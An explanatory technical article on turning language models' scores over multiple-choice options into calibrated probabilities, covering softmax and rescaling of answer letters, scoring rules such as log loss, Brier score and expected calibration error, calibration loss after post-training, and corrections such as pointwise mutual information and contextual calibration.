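# Converting language model scores over answer options into calibrated probabilities

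## Answer scores, credences and calibration

A language model can assign a number to each option of a multiple-choice question. Researchers use these numbers to judge how sure the model is and whether to trust its confidence, but the numbers often don't behave like probabilities. Suppose an evaluator asks a model, in four separate queries, how likely each of options A to D is to be correct, and it replies 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Exactly one option is correct, so the probabilities must sum to 1, but these sum to 1.40. Different methods of removing the 0.40 excess give option A a probability anywhere from about 0.64 to about 0.83.

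Each raw number is a *score*. The model's *credence* in an option is its degree of belief, if it has one, that the option is correct. Much of the disagreement about conversion concerns how to get from scores to credences, starting with where the scores come from.

### From logits to token probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step it computes one number, a *logit*, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all the results. With z for a logit and T for an adjustable setting, the temperature:

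pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature T = 1, the exponentials of the logits are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. Dividing each by their sum, 19.125, gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. With the same logits, lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens the distribution and raises the top token's probability to 0.869, while raising it to 2 flattens the distribution and reduces that probability to 0.453.

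Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because the constant cancels in the division. Logits are log-probabilities up to an additive constant shared by all tokens, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so only the differences between them determine the probabilities. In the toy case, the top two logits differ by 1.15, which makes the top token about 3.2 times as probable as the runner-up.

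The program then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. These probabilities are about which token comes next, so a 64% chance that the next token is "A" is not necessarily a 64% belief that option A is true.

### The scores an evaluator can obtain

**Answer-letter probability.** The evaluator ends the prompt with "Answer:" and reads off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses this method on MMLU, a large exam-style test with four options per question. The four probabilities add up to less than one because the model also gives some probability to other tokens. A chat model, for example, may put some on an opening such as "Certainly".

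**Answer-text probability.** The evaluator can instead score the full wording of an option by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This lowers the scores of long answers, because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. The usual correction is to take the geometric mean, which is the m-th root of the product for an answer of m tokens. Four tokens at 0.8 each have a product of 0.41 and a geometric mean of 0.8. The geometric means of rival answers need not sum to one, and they depend heavily on the preceding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each answer fixed across five models and four question sets and varied only the preceding text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

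**Stated distribution.** The model writes a probability for every option in one reply. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) prompted eleven models this way on the multiple-choice questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The model sees all the options together and can make the probabilities sum to one, but the researchers still had to rescale the replies where they did not.

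**Separate confidences.** The evaluator asks about each option in its own query. The model either writes a percentage or answers whether the option is true, in which case the score is P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)), computed from the token probabilities. Because the queries are separate, the confidences need not sum to one. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the example of a model that knows nothing about a person and assigns 60% to a birth in 1980 and 60% to a birth in 1990. Totals well above one are common. When the user's message supplied the answer to be rated, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found average totals over four options of roughly 135% to 243%, depending on how they asked. The 140% total in the example above is near the low end of that range. When the answer appeared as the model's own, the average totals were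 198% to 315%.

**Answer frequency.** The evaluator asks the same question many times, with random sampling on, and counts how often each option is chosen. If every reply picks exactly one option, the frequencies automatically sum to one. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that a frequency equals a credence only if the spread of the replies reflects the model's uncertainty about the world. One reason to doubt this assumption is that the frequencies also depend on temperature. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the top token would be drawn 45%, 64% or 87% of the time, depending on the temperature the evaluator chooses.

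*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement among samples and readings of the model's internal activations in 30 experimental settings, and found that they did not behave like noisy measurements of a single quantity. Agreement among samples had about twice the resolution of stated confidence (roughly, the power to tell likely-right answers from likely-wrong ones), but required about ten times as much computation.

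### Three goals for a conversion

People who convert scores into probabilities have different goals. Some want the model's credence. Some want *calibration*, which means, for example, that 70% of the answers given a probability of 0.70 are right. Others want *coherence*, which means that the numbers obey the laws of probability, including summing to one over the options.

A small example shows how these differ. Suppose that on each of many four-option questions a model has a credence of 0.70 in its favourite option and 0.10 in each of the others. The model is overconfident because its favourite is right only 55% of the time, while each other option is right 15% of the time. In the table, calibration is tested on the favourite only, as is common practice.

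| Favourite, then the other three | Equals the credence | Calibrated | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | yes | no | yes |
| 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | no | yes | no (sum 2.20) |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | no | no | yes |

The top row reports the model's credences exactly, but it is miscalibrated. Recalibrating it, as in the row below, moves the numbers away from those credences. The row of identical numbers follows an example from Matta and colleagues, in which a predictor assigns the model's overall accuracy to every answer. This predictor has zero calibration error but provides no information specific to any question.

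Real measurements also show that good calibration does not guarantee coherence. Of the three scores that Matta and colleagues tested on a 30-billion-parameter model, answer frequency had by far the lowest calibration error, and it sums to one by construction. On two-step questions, giving the model the answer to the first step leaves an easier question, so confidence measured this way should not fall, but it did in 31% of cases. Either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the frequencies do not reflect them accurately, and we cannot tell which from this result alone. If the beliefs are incoherent, no conversion could be both faithful to the model's credences and coherent.

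### Log loss, Brier score and expected calibration error

*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true option:

log loss = −ln p(true option)

A true option at 0.70 costs 0.36, and one at 0.10 costs 2.30. The *Brier score* adds up squared errors over the options, with y equal to 1 for the true option and 0 for the rest:

Brier score = Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)²

Evaluators average both scores over many questions, and lower is better. Many papers compute the Brier score on the chosen answer alone, which changes the scale. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of stated confidence on four-option questions, uses this method, so a model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875. Summing over all four options would give the same model a score of 0.75.

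Both measures reward honest reports, in the following sense. Let a model have credence q in an answer and report p. By its own lights, its expected Brier score on that answer is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. With a credence of 0.7, an honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an exaggerated report of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25. The expected log losses are 0.61 and 0.76. Statisticians call rules like these, where only an honest report minimizes the expected score, *strictly proper*. Log loss penalizes confident errors more heavily and has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates that a report of 0.99 for a wrong answer gives a Brier score of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6.

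Log loss over several options is proper only for numbers that already sum to one. It depends only on the number given to the true option, so a model could give every option 1.0 and get a perfect loss of zero. Separate confidences for each option therefore need converting to probabilities that sum to one before their log loss is meaningful. The Brier score over all options doesn't have this problem, because it also penalizes confidence in each wrong option.

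The other qualification is that reporting its own credence is the best policy only for a reporter that has nothing better to go on. An evaluator who knows the outcomes can produce forecasts that score better. In the table, the honest row would average a Brier score of 0.66 over all four options, and the calibrated row 0.63. A conversion that lowers log loss or the Brier score has produced better forecasts, but those forecasts may be further from the model's credence.

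*Expected calibration error* (ECE) works differently. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. With nₘ answers in bin m and N in all:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − average confidenceₘ|

For the four rows of the table, ECE on the favourite is 0.15, 0, 0 and 0.42. The honest row has a higher (worse) ECE than the row of identical numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) describe the same weakness in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, where they note that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence.

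The ECE can be large even when a forecaster is not overconfident. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) consider a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, where these probabilities vary between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster reports them exactly, almost every reported value occurs only once, so the observed frequency at that value is 0 or 1, and the ECE without bins is at least one third. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 pools all the events at one value, and the ECE shrinks toward zero as the sample grows.

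Binning reduces this penalty on detailed forecasts but does not remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, show that with m bins and n samples the truthful forecaster's sampling error is of order √(m/n), compared with √(1/n) for the constant forecaster. In their tests on image classifiers, going from 5 bins to 2,000 reversed the relation between calibration error and predictive quality. Hartline and colleagues constructed a better measure for forecasts scored together as a batch, which rewards truthful reports and still detects miscalibration. When outcomes arrive one after another, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that no measure can do both exactly. Ordinary ECE remains common in work on language models, so a conversion that only moves every reported probability toward the average accuracy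 can look like an improvement.

### Why the options must cover every possibility

Forcing scores to sum to one assumes that the true answer is on the list. If it isn't, the rescaling creates unwarranted confidence in wrong options. For example, a model might score four wrong options at 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. The total of 0.20 sensibly implies that the answer is probably something else, but dividing each score by that total raises the leading wrong option to a probability of 0.5.

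An evaluator also cannot count on the model to indicate that the correct answer is missing from the list. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They told nine models to abstain if no listed option was valid and said that wrong choices would be penalized. The models still picked a wrong option in 9.9% to 52.2% of cases. On questions that a model had earlier answered correctly in every run, the rate was 8.6% to 45.5%. These results make it doubtful that low total confidence across the listed options will reliably reveal an incomplete list, although they record choices rather than confidences.

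Wang and Stengel-Eskin guard against this problem by dividing by the total only when it exceeds one, which would leave the scores in the 0.20 case unchanged. But if the total exceeds one and the correct answer is missing, their rule still assigns a total probability of one to wrong options. An evaluator who isn't sure the list contains the correct answer can add "none of these" as an option and score it like the others. The options must also be mutually exclusive. If "0.5" and "1/2" both appear, their scores count the same answer twice. The options scored 0.90, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 are assumed to include the correct answer and to be mutually exclusive, so their scores must be reduced by a total of 0.40.

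## Rescaling the probabilities of the answer tokens

The most common conversion divides each answer letter's probability by the sum for all the answer letters. In a typical version, from *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, Song and Park (2026) instruct the model to reply with one letter only, take the four letters' logits at the end of the prompt and apply a softmax to them.

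This method has strong advantages. It needs only one run of the model and no sampling. The options appear together in the prompt, and raising one letter's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Dividing by the sum of the letters' probabilities also gives an exact conditional probability, the chance that the model produces a given letter if it produces one of the listed letters. Most other conversions have no such exact interpretation.

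### What the division does

The softmax divides every letter's exp(z) by the same sum over the whole vocabulary, so that sum cancels when the evaluator divides by the letters' total:

pᵢ / (p_A + p_B + p_C + p_D) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D))

Rescaling the probabilities and taking a softmax over the four logits are therefore the same operation.

Suppose the evaluator puts the earlier four-option question to the model in this form and reads 0.56, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04 for A to D. The other 20% of the probability is on tokens such as "The" and "Certainly". Dividing by 0.80 gives 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Option A is about 4.7 times as probable as B both before and after the division.

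The 0.70 is the probability that the model's reply opens with A, given that it opens with one of the four letters. That much is always true. Whether 0.70 is also the probability that the model would settle on A, however its reply opens, depends on the missing 20%. He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, split a letter's probability into two factors:

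p(letter | question) = p(letter | question, format) × p(format | question)

In the example, the model replies with a letter straight away with probability 0.80 (the format factor), and 70% of those replies are A (the answer factor). If the choice of format is independent of the choice of answer, replies that open with "The answer is" also go on to A 70% of the time, so the overall probability of A is 0.56 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.70 and the conversion is exact. But if the model tends to open with a sentence when its answer is less certain, and such replies reach A only 30% of the time, the overall probability is 0.62. Without information about those replies, it could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.76. The width of this range is the probability that a reply doesn't start with a letter, so the letters' total probability is worth reporting next to the result.

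He and colleagues found good evidence that much of the missing probability concerns format, at least in *base models*, which have learned only to predict the next token of ordinary text. Without examples in the prompt, Llama base models put little probability on the letters as a group, and their raw letter probabilities were too low for their accuracy. Five worked examples taught the models the format, and calibration improved sharply. Writing the options as "(A)" instead of "A" also helped, because the opening bracket settles the format and leaves only the choice of answer when the model reaches the letter.

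### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Some of the missing probability belongs to replies that end in a different answer or in a refusal. To measure how often this matters, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, had six chat models write full replies and compared the option given in each reply with the most probable letter at the first position. The table gives their results on MMLU, where they asked the models for a single letter.

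| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

On survey questions about public issues, the first token and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama model. The prompt also influenced the first token more. When it included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token method chose C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, while the written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers were more stable when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens and written answers agreed and were about equally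 stable.

Defenders of rescaling can reply that these failures come from models that did not follow the requested format. Disagreement fell steeply with size in the Llama family, and the gap in accuracy shrank from 6.1 points to 1.7. A stricter prompt also helps. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked four open models survey questions, told them to answer with one letter and showed them three examples of the format. They compared the rescaled letter probabilities with the answers in 100 sampled replies, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical distributions. The mean similarity was 0.980, and the worst model scored 0.960. This shows that the rescaled probabilities match a model's behaviour when the model keeps to the format. The test did not measure what the models would have answered at length, because the sampled replies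 were also meant to be single letters.

Refusals are harder to classify. When Llama 2 7B wrote out its replies, it refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, yet it still assigned probabilities to the answer letters. Those probabilities are misleading for predicting what users will see, but they may be useful for estimating the model's credence, since a model can favour an option and still decline to name it.

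### Letters that the interface does not return

An evaluator who runs the model themselves can read every logit, but commercial interfaces often return log-probabilities for only the 20 most probable tokens, which may not include every answer letter. Before treating a letter as missing, the evaluator should add up the probabilities of its variants, such as the letter with and without a leading space. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) do this for words in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, adding the probabilities of "red", "Red" and the same two with a leading space.

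For letters that are still missing, Jian and colleagues first compute the probability that the returned tokens leave over:

r = max(0, 1 − Σ p over the returned tokens)

If K letters are missing, each of them provisionally receives

p = min(r / K, smallest probability among the returned letters)

and a final division makes all the letters sum to one. If the interface returns no letters at all, every option gets the same probability.

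Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.06, D is missing, and the probabilities of the 20 returned tokens sum to 0.99. Then r is 0.01, which is below the cap of 0.06, so D receives 0.01. Dividing the four values by their sum, 0.97, gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.722, 0.206, 0.062 and 0.010.

This rule can give a missing letter far too much probability. A token outside the top 20 cannot be more probable than the twentieth token, so the twentieth token's probability is a tighter cap than that of the least probable returned letter. If the twentieth token has a probability of 0.0005, D has at most 0.0005, a twentieth of what the rule assigns. The difference barely changes A's probability, but it matters for log loss. If D is correct, the loss is 4.6 under the rule and at least 7.6 under the tighter cap. Setting D to zero would make the loss infinite. The equal split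 for replies with no letters is also risky, because 0.25 for each option looks like complete uncertainty when the model may have started its reply with a word instead of a letter. Leaving such questions out and reporting how many there were would be more informative.

When an interface returns no log-probabilities, the evaluator can sample one-letter replies at temperature 1 and use the frequency of each answer as its probability. The comparison by Jian and colleagues suggests that this approximates the same distribution well, but it costs much more and gives less detail. With 100 replies, the estimate of a true probability of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.05. An option with a true probability of 0.01 will be missing from 37% of such samples, so anyone using log loss has to decide how to handle zero counts.

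### Calibration before and after post-training

The classic evidence that letter probabilities can be well calibrated comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on several multiple-choice collections, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. On every collection, the largest models' letter probabilities were close to how often the answers were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with examples in the prompt, but was worse when the model had to write out an option's full text instead of its letter.

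In the same experiments, replacing option D in MMLU with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy and made calibration on D much worse, because even the largest model gave that option too little probability. When an option set may be incomplete, adding "none of these" therefore does not guarantee that the model will choose it when it should.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect good calibration in base models, which are trained to minimize log loss. Suppose a model gave 70% to its top answers on some recognizable group of questions but was right only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and the adjustment is simple enough that training should already have made it. The paper proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. It assumes,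 plausibly, that training actually makes these adjustments. In more than 650 experiments with open-ended questions, nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with under a billion parameters.

This argument no longer applies after *post-training*, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, the model learns to produce replies that people rate highly. This training rewards whole replies and does not penalize the model for giving an answer letter too high a probability. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so confident guessing is the better policy.

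The best-known measurement of how post-training affects calibration is from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the model's expected calibration error was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints the report's two calibration charts and, like Nakkiran and colleagues, attributes the pretrained model's good calibration to its training loss.

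An error of 0.074 is still moderate, and other results from the period were mixed. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF model looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. Post-training seems to have exaggerated the differences between the options' scores in that model without destroying the information in them.

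Studies disagree about which stage of post-training does the damage:

- *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) blames instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies. RLHF afterwards added little further harm.
- He and colleagues followed a Mistral model through both stages. Its confidence on MMLU did not change during instruction tuning and rose sharply during direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.
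- Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in the same family of models, using sampled open-ended answers instead of letters.

The training data may explain part of the disagreement. The first of these studies found that poorly distributed synthetic data did extra harm, and a model calibrated on one kind of text may lose that calibration when it is trained to imitate another. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) suggests that the training objective also matters. In its experiments on a small Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, further supervised training, which again minimizes log loss, restored calibrated confidence. Further reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy mainly by raising accuracy.

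Uncorrected calibration errors in more recent models can be large. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an expected calibration error of 21.2% for GPT-4o. For a version of Llama 3.1 8B after instruction tuning and DPO, tested on medical questions, the error was 25.2%. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o mini returned a raw confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Dividing by the sum cannot correct these scores, because when one letter has all the probability, the sum is already 1.

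Defenders of rescaling can fairly reply that the overconfidence comes from the logits, not the conversion. An overconfident model may really have overconfident credences, and a faithful method should report them. But this defense works only if a letter's probability still expresses a credence after post-training, and it may instead reflect a policy about what to say. For example, a model with a credence of 0.70 in A that has learned always to give its best guess would put nearly all its probability on the letter A. Calibration results alone cannot distinguish this model from one that is certain, because both would assign their answers a probability of about 1.0 and could be right 70% of the time.

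### Letter probabilities after written reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. An evaluator who reads the letters after the chain obtains the probability of each answer given both the question and that particular chain. The probability given the question alone is an average over all the chains c that the model might have written:

P(A | question) = Σ_c P(c | question) · P(A | question, c)

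Suppose seven out of ten reasoning chains lead to A and three lead to B, and after each chain the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the letter that chain reached. The probabilities after any single chain then show near-certainty, and three times out of ten that near-certainty is in B. Averaging the probabilities over all the chains gives about 0.69 for A and 0.30 for B.

Experiments suggest that real chains behave much like this. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked three open reasoning models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, through mathematics, logic and science questions. Confidence in the final answer jumped rather than building up gradually. In the gpt-oss-20b results on mathematics, it was usually near either its level without any reasoning or its level after the full chain. The jump came on average closer to the middle of the chain than to its end, so the model had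 often settled on an answer long before an evaluator would read the letters.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows how strongly earlier text can determine a model's answer. On 200 mathematical questions with images, the researchers had a model reason and answer, then do so again with everything still in context. The first answer had a log-probability clearly below zero, but later answers had log-probabilities close to zero, or a probability of almost one. On another set of image questions, models also tended to assign more confidence to wrong answers when the reasoning mentioned them more often. These models handle images as well as text, so the size of the effect may differ in text-only models, but the mechanism does not depend on images.

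One way around the problem is to read the probabilities of the answer letters before any reasoning. These probabilities are meaningful, but on hard questions they can be very different from the probabilities after reasoning. The other way is to sample many reasoning chains and average over them, which gives up the method's main advantage, its low compute use.

Averaging also does not guarantee calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 replies per question and found that base models were underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often led by only a small margin. Post-trained models were underconfident on those problems and overconfident on competition-level ones. Such failures are expected in theory, because a model that cannot yet predict which answer its reasoning will reach cannot adjust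 its probabilities in advance.

### Chances stated in the prompt

Most calibration tests don't establish what probability a model should assign to an answer on a single question. A question about a weighted coin does, because the right probability follows from the prompt. Lovering and colleagues built about 200,000 problems of this kind. In a typical one, someone draws a marble at random from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model must fill in its colour. The correct probability for red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

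The researchers tested eight open models, each in a base and a chat version, and four OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. Instruction tuning helped the models keep to the valid options. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, put 38% of its probability on the two colours as a base model and 80% as a chat model. But the chat models divided that probability badly. Their distance from the correct probabilities, where zero is perfect, was between 0.30 and 0.55, while a crude rule that always gives 70% to the more likely colour scored 0.15. On the marble problems, instruction tuning also cut the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are, to 47% of the correct level.

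The researchers explicitly told the chat models to match their outputs to the numbers in the prompt. This weakens the objection that the prompts ask for a colour and that the likelier one is a sensible answer. On that reading, the test would show only that a chat model's token probabilities are not statements about chance, which is unsurprising. But if the models were simply naming the likelier colour, that would also count against reading their letter probabilities as credences, since a multiple-choice question likewise invites them to pick the likeliest option.

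The defence is stronger for base models, for which letter probabilities have the best record. The test provides little evidence about these models because they put so little probability on the listed colours that the researchers left their calibration scores out of the main comparison. The test also included no models newer than 2024, and later ones may do better.

Some errors do not fit a policy of choosing the likelier option. When purple was listed first, GPT-4o mini favoured purple in all 100 versions of the problem, including the half with more white marbles. When white was listed first, it tended to choose the more numerous colour. Dividing the two probabilities by their sum cannot remove this bias, because it leaves their ratio unchanged.

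## Correcting for wording, length and answer letters

GPT-4o mini's preference for purple when purple came first is one case of a wider problem. A score depends partly on how plausible the option is as an answer and partly on how probable the model finds that string of tokens anyway. Models tend to favour common words over rare ones, short answers over long ones, and some answer letters over others. Rescaling preserves all these preferences, so many researchers argue that an evaluator should remove them first. Most of their corrections take the same form:

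corrected score = score given the question / score without the question

The methods differ in how they estimate the denominator. The main objection to them is that the denominator can also reflect knowledge about the world.

### Synonyms that split an answer's probability

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, use that term for the way different wordings of one answer split its probability. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". A model that isn't shown the options gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, and "whirlpool bath" gets little. In a question about why a bar closed, GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which makes the second wording roughly 50 times less probable.

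The direct remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of each option. Nobody can list them all, but Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, show how to limit the possible damage. If the listed options have a total probability of M, unlisted wordings have at most 1 − M. They cannot change which option leads if

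1 − M < p₁ − p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the two highest option probabilities. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the missing 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.20, so the leader is safe. The probabilities are less safe. If the missing 0.10 all belonged to other words for "puddle", its rescaled probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.39.

Listing the answer options in the prompt prevents most of the loss of probability to unlisted wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on three question sets and found that nearly all the probability fell on the answer letters when the prompt listed the options and included one worked example. With two examples, unlisted wordings could have changed the instruction-tuned models' choices on at most 5% of questions.

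Competition between wordings still matters when the labels are words, such as the names of emotions. Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026), in *The Silent Vote*, approximate the sum over synonyms by giving each label ℓ a share of the probability of similar tokens:

score(ℓ) = Σᵥ P(v) · max(0, cos(v, ℓ) − 0.8)

The sum covers the 50 most probable tokens v, and cos is the cosine similarity between the model's output embeddings of v and ℓ. Dividing each score by the total makes the scores sum to one. Suppose "joy" has a probability of 0.10, "sadness" 0.02 and the unlisted word "grief" 0.12. "Grief" and "sadness" have a similarity of 0.9, and no other pair of words has a similarity above 0.8. Simple rescaling gives joy 0.83. The formula gives joy 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.020 and sadness 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.1 = 0.016, so joy gets 0.56 after the division. The similarity measure is the weak point, because words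 that appear in similar contexts need not mean the same thing.

### Pointwise mutual information

Holtzman and colleagues avoid listing synonyms by asking how much the question raises the probability of each option. Their score is a form of *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short text that leads up to an answer without asking a question, such as "? the answer is:". The invented numbers below show how the correction can reverse a ranking.

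| | Puddle | Whirlpool bath |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the question | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| Probability given the neutral prompt | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| Ratio | 2 | 20 |
| PMI (log of the ratio) | 0.69 | 3.00 |

Rescaling the raw probabilities gives "puddle" 0.75. Rescaling the ratios gives "whirlpool bath" 0.91.

In tests of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models on 16 sets of questions, PMI had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets, depending on the model. With the largest GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, PMI raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0%.

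It is less clear that the gains came from removing surface form competition. To test this, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of cause-and-effect questions so that the model scored the same sentence after each option. Wordings cannot compete in this setup, so if removing that competition explained the gains, raw probabilities should do as well as PMI did on the original questions. Raw probabilities fell more than five points short of that for three of the four GPT-3 models, and for all four they stayed within two points of the raw result on the original questions. The researchers suggest that the reversed sentences were less natural. That may be right, but the source of PMI's advantage remains uncertain.

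### Length normalization

Taking the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities corrects for length, but the result is not a probability. Suppose a model must choose among 25 two-token answers, and in each one the first token has probability 0.04 and the second, given the first, has probability 1. Each answer then has probability 0.04, and these sum to 1, whereas the geometric means are √(0.04 × 1) = 0.20 each and sum to 5.

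The same arithmetic favours answers with predictable endings. If "Health" is one token with probability 0.10 and "Business & Finance" is three tokens with probabilities 0.03, 0.90 and 1.00, the labels have probabilities of 0.10 and 0.027 but geometric means of 0.10 and 0.30. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found this pattern when Llama 3.1 8B sorted questions by topic. With raw probabilities, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often, while with length normalization it overused "Business & Finance".

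Length normalization changes confidence even when all the options are equally long and there is no length bias to remove. When every option has m tokens, it takes the m-th root of each probability and rescales, which is the same as a softmax over the log-probabilities at temperature m. With four-token options, probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.36, 0.24, 0.22 and 0.18, so the leading option loses about half its probability.

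Holtzman and colleagues suggest that length normalization sometimes works because longer answers tend to be less probable without the question, so the method imitates PMI. With the largest GPT-3, length normalization raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, tested the method on more than 12,000 questions from Spanish healthcare exams. In English, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 54% of the time when options were scored by geometric mean and 83% when it wrote the number of its answer. They attribute the gap partly to scoring each option separately, which prevents the model from ruling options out by comparison.

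### Contextual calibration

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, dealt with classification tasks that have a fixed set of labels. Their method, *contextual calibration*, has three steps:

1. Keep the whole prompt, including any worked examples, but replace the input with something empty of content, such as "N/A".
2. Read the label probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. Call the result for label i bᵢ.
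3. For each real input, divide the rescaled probability pᵢ by bᵢ.

In one prompt for judging whether reviews were positive, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive, although the input expresses no opinion. This bias came from the labels and from the choice and order of the worked examples, so the evaluator has to measure it again for every prompt. Correcting for the bias raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

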